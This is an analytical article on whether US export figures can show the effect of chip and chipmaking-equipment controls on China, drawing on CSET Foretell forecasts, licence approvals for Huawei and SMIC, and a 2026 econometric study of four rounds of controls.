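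Ten weeks after the listing, the crowd's final forecast gave a 9 percent chance that chip exports would be below $3.9 billion, which would have been a fall of more than a quarter from the average rate between November and January. Most forecasters evidently did not expect the listing to cause a collapse in chip exports. That was a reasonable view even without trade data, since SMIC makes chips and the listing mainly threatened its supply of equipment. Foretell voided the question on equipment exports in the same period, which would have tested the crowd's view of the listing's effects more directly.

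The October 2022 rules came too late to change the year's total much. At the early 2021 rate of $6.6 billion a year, equipment exports for 2022 would still have reached about $5 billion even if every shipment had stopped on 7 October.

The crowd's final forecast gave only a 2 percent chance of equipment exports below $5 billion, but this arithmetic would justify a low probability whatever forecasters thought of the rules. The split between the two middle ranges is more informative. Forecasters who expected the rules to cut shipments sharply had reason to favor the $5–6 billion range, while those who expected little immediate effect had reason to favor the $6–7 billion range. The crowd gave the higher range 51 percent and the lower one 30 percent. It may have underestimated the effect of the rules, but out-of-date forecasts would have produced the same tilt towards the higher range.

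## Do export values show whether export controls are working?

Export values can show that trade has departed from its earlier trend, but they cannot by themselves show that export controls caused the change. US chip exports to China rose through the first half of 2021, after Washington had restricted both Huawei and SMIC. They then fell, mostly before the broad rules of October 2022 were announced. The totals alone therefore don't show that the earlier restrictions failed or that the October 2022 rules caused the decline.

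### Forecasts as a warning signal

CSET wanted Foretell's forecasts to work as an alarm. If the crowd expects a metric to end up far from the projection of past data, policymakers have a reason to look into it before the official figures arrive. CSET hoped to build a tool that would flag such shifts automatically, using a measure called trend departure:

trend departure = (value − projected value) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval

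Dividing by the width of the interval puts steady and volatile metrics on the same scale. CSET's worked example used total goods trade between the United States and China in 2020, which had an interval $151 billion wide.

| | Value | Distance from projection | Trend departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $635 billion | – | 0 |
| Crowd's mean forecast | $510 billion | −$125 billion | −0.8 |
| Actual trade | $560 billion | −$75 billion | −0.5 |

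The crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall below the trend but overestimated the shortfall. Its error, the difference between the predicted and actual departures, was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the projection. CSET classed departures below 0.3 as none, those from 0.3 to 1 as moderate and those above 1 as large, and acknowledged that these cutoffs were arbitrary. Both the predicted and actual departures were moderate on this scale. That label is rather mild for the actual departure, though, because 0.5 is already at the edge of the interval if the interval extends equally far on both sides of the projection.

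CSET ran the same calculation on the first 16 metrics whose questions had settled, which included total US-China trade but not chip exports. It published two versions of the results, and the crowd was more accurate than the projection in both. In the version preserved in the forecasting archive, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd did better on nine metrics, worse on two and about equally well on five. In the version on CSET's own website, the mean errors were 0.34 and 0.56, and the crowd did better on eight metrics, worse on three and about equally well on five. The versions differ on at least one outcome. Defense Department contracts for AI ended above the projection in the first and below it in the second.

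Two metrics account for half of the crowd's advantage in the archived version. One is the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, and the other is the share of O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, that went to Chinese nationals. Without them, the mean errors would be about 0.24 for the crowd and 0.40 for the projection. (CSET's table lists one projection error as 0.5 where its other figures imply 0.9, and these sums use 0.9.)

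The projections were also easier to beat than they would have been in a calmer year. Five of the 16 values fell outside the 95 percent interval, when fewer than one would be expected to. The pandemic is a likely reason, since no extrapolation of earlier data could have anticipated the spread of remote work.

CSET warned that the sample was small and that some questions had stayed open during the period they covered. It rechecked the riskiest cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference. It still said it would close future questions before the forecast period began, but it did not do so for the 2022 questions on chip and equipment exports.

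### Why chip exports rose in 2021

Much of the rise came from demand that had little to do with export controls. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) reported in *Electronic Products* that US semiconductor exports to all countries grew 18.4 percent in 2021, to $32.4 billion. It attributed the growth to larger volumes and higher unit prices as the world economy recovered and people bought computers to work and study at home. China was among the main destinations for the increase.

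*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that both American and EU chip exports to China kept rising until the second half of 2021, as did both regions' exports to the rest of the world. It gives strong demand and the global chip shortage as the likely reasons. Because EU exports rose too, the rise in American exports is weak evidence about whether American restrictions were working.

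The USITC also gives a reason specific to China. It states that Huawei and SMIC stockpiled chips to soften the effect of US sanctions that took effect in September 2021. That date does not appear in the primary record. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Huawei in 2019 and 2020 and listed SMIC in December 2020. The commission almost certainly meant September 2020, when the grace period for foreign-made Huawei chips ended, as JD Supra reported, and the first notice on SMIC came out. The two news articles it cites date from February and April 2021, before the sanctions date it gives.

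The correction weakens the stockpiling explanation. If sanctions had begun in September 2021, the rise in exports in the first half of that year would look like a rush to buy before the deadline. But the deadline was in September 2020, so such a rush would have raised exports that year instead. Chinese companies may still have been stockpiling in 2021 because they feared further restrictions. Khan notes that Huawei stockpiled American components for a year before its listing in 2019. By 2021, however, Huawei and SMIC could buy American goods only if their suppliers had licences.

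Many suppliers to Huawei and SMIC received licenses to sell them US goods. Freifeld and Alper (2021), in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, reported figures for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021 that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had obtained from the Commerce Department.

| | Licences approved | Value | Approved for non-sensitive goods |
|---|---|---|---|
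| Suppliers to Huawei | 113 | $61 billion | 80 |
| Suppliers to SMIC | 188 | Nearly $42 billion | 121 |

The non-sensitive goods needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. For Huawei, the bureau approved 113 of 169 applications, according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. For SMIC, it approved more than 90 percent and denied less than 1 percent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024).

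These approvals help explain how exports could grow despite the listings, but their dollar values are a poor measure of trade. They total about $103 billion, more than 15 times the value of all US chip exports to China in the first half of 2021. The Commerce Department told Freifeld and Alper that approved goods are not necessarily shipped and that exporters use only about half of all licences. Exporters usually have four years to use a licence. Some of the approved goods were probably not chips, and some may have been foreign-made products that needed a US licence but would not appear in US export statistics.

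Foretell's forecasters could not have used the licence figures, because the committee released them in October 2021, a month after Foretell had resolved the first chip question. The figures cover a period that began two days before that question opened. Licensing policy can also change without a new rule. In March 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) was still asking the bureau whether it had stopped issuing new licences for Huawei.

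### What a dollar total leaves out

The total for chips, heading 8542, includes both the most advanced processors and the mature chips in cars and household appliances. The US restrictions of 2022 and 2023 targeted the advanced ones. If sales of those collapsed while sales of mature chips grew, the total might barely change.

Export value also combines price and quantity. Suppose the United States sells China 100 million chips at an average of $50, for a total of $5 billion. A control then cuts the number of chips by 20 percent, while a shortage raises the average price by 30 percent. China receives 80 million chips at $65 each, and the export value rises to $5.2 billion.

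The US export total omits many chips designed by American companies. Khan explains that when a US company has its chips made in Taiwan and shipped from there to China, American trade statistics count neither the chips nor the exported design. The August 2022 controls cover Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, and Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Any effect of those controls on chips shipped straight from Taiwan would appear in Taiwan's export figures.

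A fall in exports also does not prove that a control has achieved its purpose. In 2015, the United States restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing centres that had been using Intel processors. Khan judges that the ban backfired. The centres switched to processors designed in China, and their Sunway TaihuLight was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. American exports of the Intel processors would have fallen as the policy intended, while China's computing power grew.

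The main argument for using export values is that they are public, they are published every month, and anyone can check them. The licence data, by contrast, became public only because a congressional committee voted to release them. Analysts who disagree about a control can also agree in advance on which export figures would count against each of their views, which is much harder to do if the question is just whether the policy is succeeding.

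CSET meant the figure to be read alongside others, such as China's total imports and the toolmakers' revenue. The results of Foretell's own questions suggest that China could lose a large part of its direct chip purchases from the United States with little effect on its total supply, provided that other sellers remained available. China imported more than $380 billion of chips in 2021, counted under the same heading, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020). Even at the high rate of the first half of that year, direct US exports would have made up less than 4 percent of this. For equipment, the US share was higher, at roughly 13 to 17 percent in 2022.

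### Estimating the effect of the controls

Measuring a control's effect requires an estimate of what trade would have been without it. Bonnet and colleagues built one from monthly UN Comtrade data for January 2017 to August 2024. They covered exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in 32 product codes, and studied four rounds of US controls, introduced in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

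Their method compares three differences at once: before and after a control, China and other destinations, controlled and uncontrolled products. Suppose exports of a controlled chip to China fall by 30 percent while exports of the same chip to other countries fall by 10 percent. That leaves a gap of 20 points. If uncontrolled semiconductor products show a gap of 5 points between China and elsewhere, something besides the control was probably depressing trade with China, so the estimated effect shrinks to about 15 points. In simplified form, the model is:

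expected exports = exp(β × After × China × Controlled + fixed effects)

Each of the three named variables equals 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. The fixed effects control for influences such as a general slump in trade with China or a worldwide shortage of one product. For US chips, β was −0.243, which means a fall of 21.6 percent (exp(−0.243) − 1 = −0.216). The table shows the main results, with intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

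| Exports of controlled products to China | Estimated effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| US chips | −21.6% | −39% to 0% |
| US equipment | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| Other countries' chips | 0% | −12% to +14% |
| Other countries' equipment | +66.2% | +38% to +100% |

The fall in US chip exports is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in this model, which the researchers prefer. A second model, limited to months with some trade, gives a larger and more clearly significant fall of 36 percent. However, US chip exports to China began falling in the second half of 2021, before three of the four rounds of controls, while exports to the rest of the world held fairly steady. The estimated effect of the later rules could therefore include part of that earlier decline. The researchers tested for earlier trends in other countries' exports but report no such test for US exports.

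The estimated change in US equipment exports to China is not statistically significant, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by two thirds, or about $11.45 billion a year. The estimated increase was 139 percent for the European Union, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan. US suppliers lost share in a booming market, so they may well have lost sales because of the controls, even though their exports did not clearly fall.

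It is less certain how much of the foreign increase the controls caused, because China was subsidizing new chip factories at the time and its companies were buying early in case Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own controls, as they expected. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, the estimate dropped to about 37 percent but remained clearly significant.

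Taiwan was the exception. Its exports of controlled chips to China fell by 25.8 percent and its equipment exports by 37.7 percent, which the researchers link to its close ties with the American chip industry. A US policy therefore seems to have substantially reduced exports that US export figures do not include.

The study leaves out Entity List measures, so it cannot show whether the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC reduced exports in early 2021, the period covered by Foretell's first chip question.

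### The fall in late 2022 and newer ways around the figures

US equipment exports to China reportedly halved in late 2022. The timing suggests that the October rules contributed, but they were probably not the only cause, because American and European equipment exports to the rest of the world also began to decline in the second half of that year. Bonnet and colleagues, who smoothed the monthly figures and used a wider definition of equipment, describe the decline in US exports after October as mild.

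A sudden drop would be consistent with the crowd's forecast for equipment exports being too high. If these exports ran at half the rate in the last three months of 2022 as in the first nine, the year's total implies an earlier rate of about $6.7 billion a year, which is within the range the crowd favoured.

By 2025, direct exports had become a poor measure of American companies' equipment business in China. The United States shipped about $2 billion of equipment directly to China, while US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from Chinese customers. Most of the difference must have come from machines and parts shipped from other countries, and from services such as maintenance, which do not count as goods exports.

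Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A chip exported to a data centre in Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia, whoever uses it. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Figures on goods exported to China cannot show whether that rule is working.

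Forecasters can also predict China's technical progress directly. In 2026, RAND compared forecasts from an expert panel and a crowd on Chinese lithography, the technology for printing circuit patterns onto silicon.
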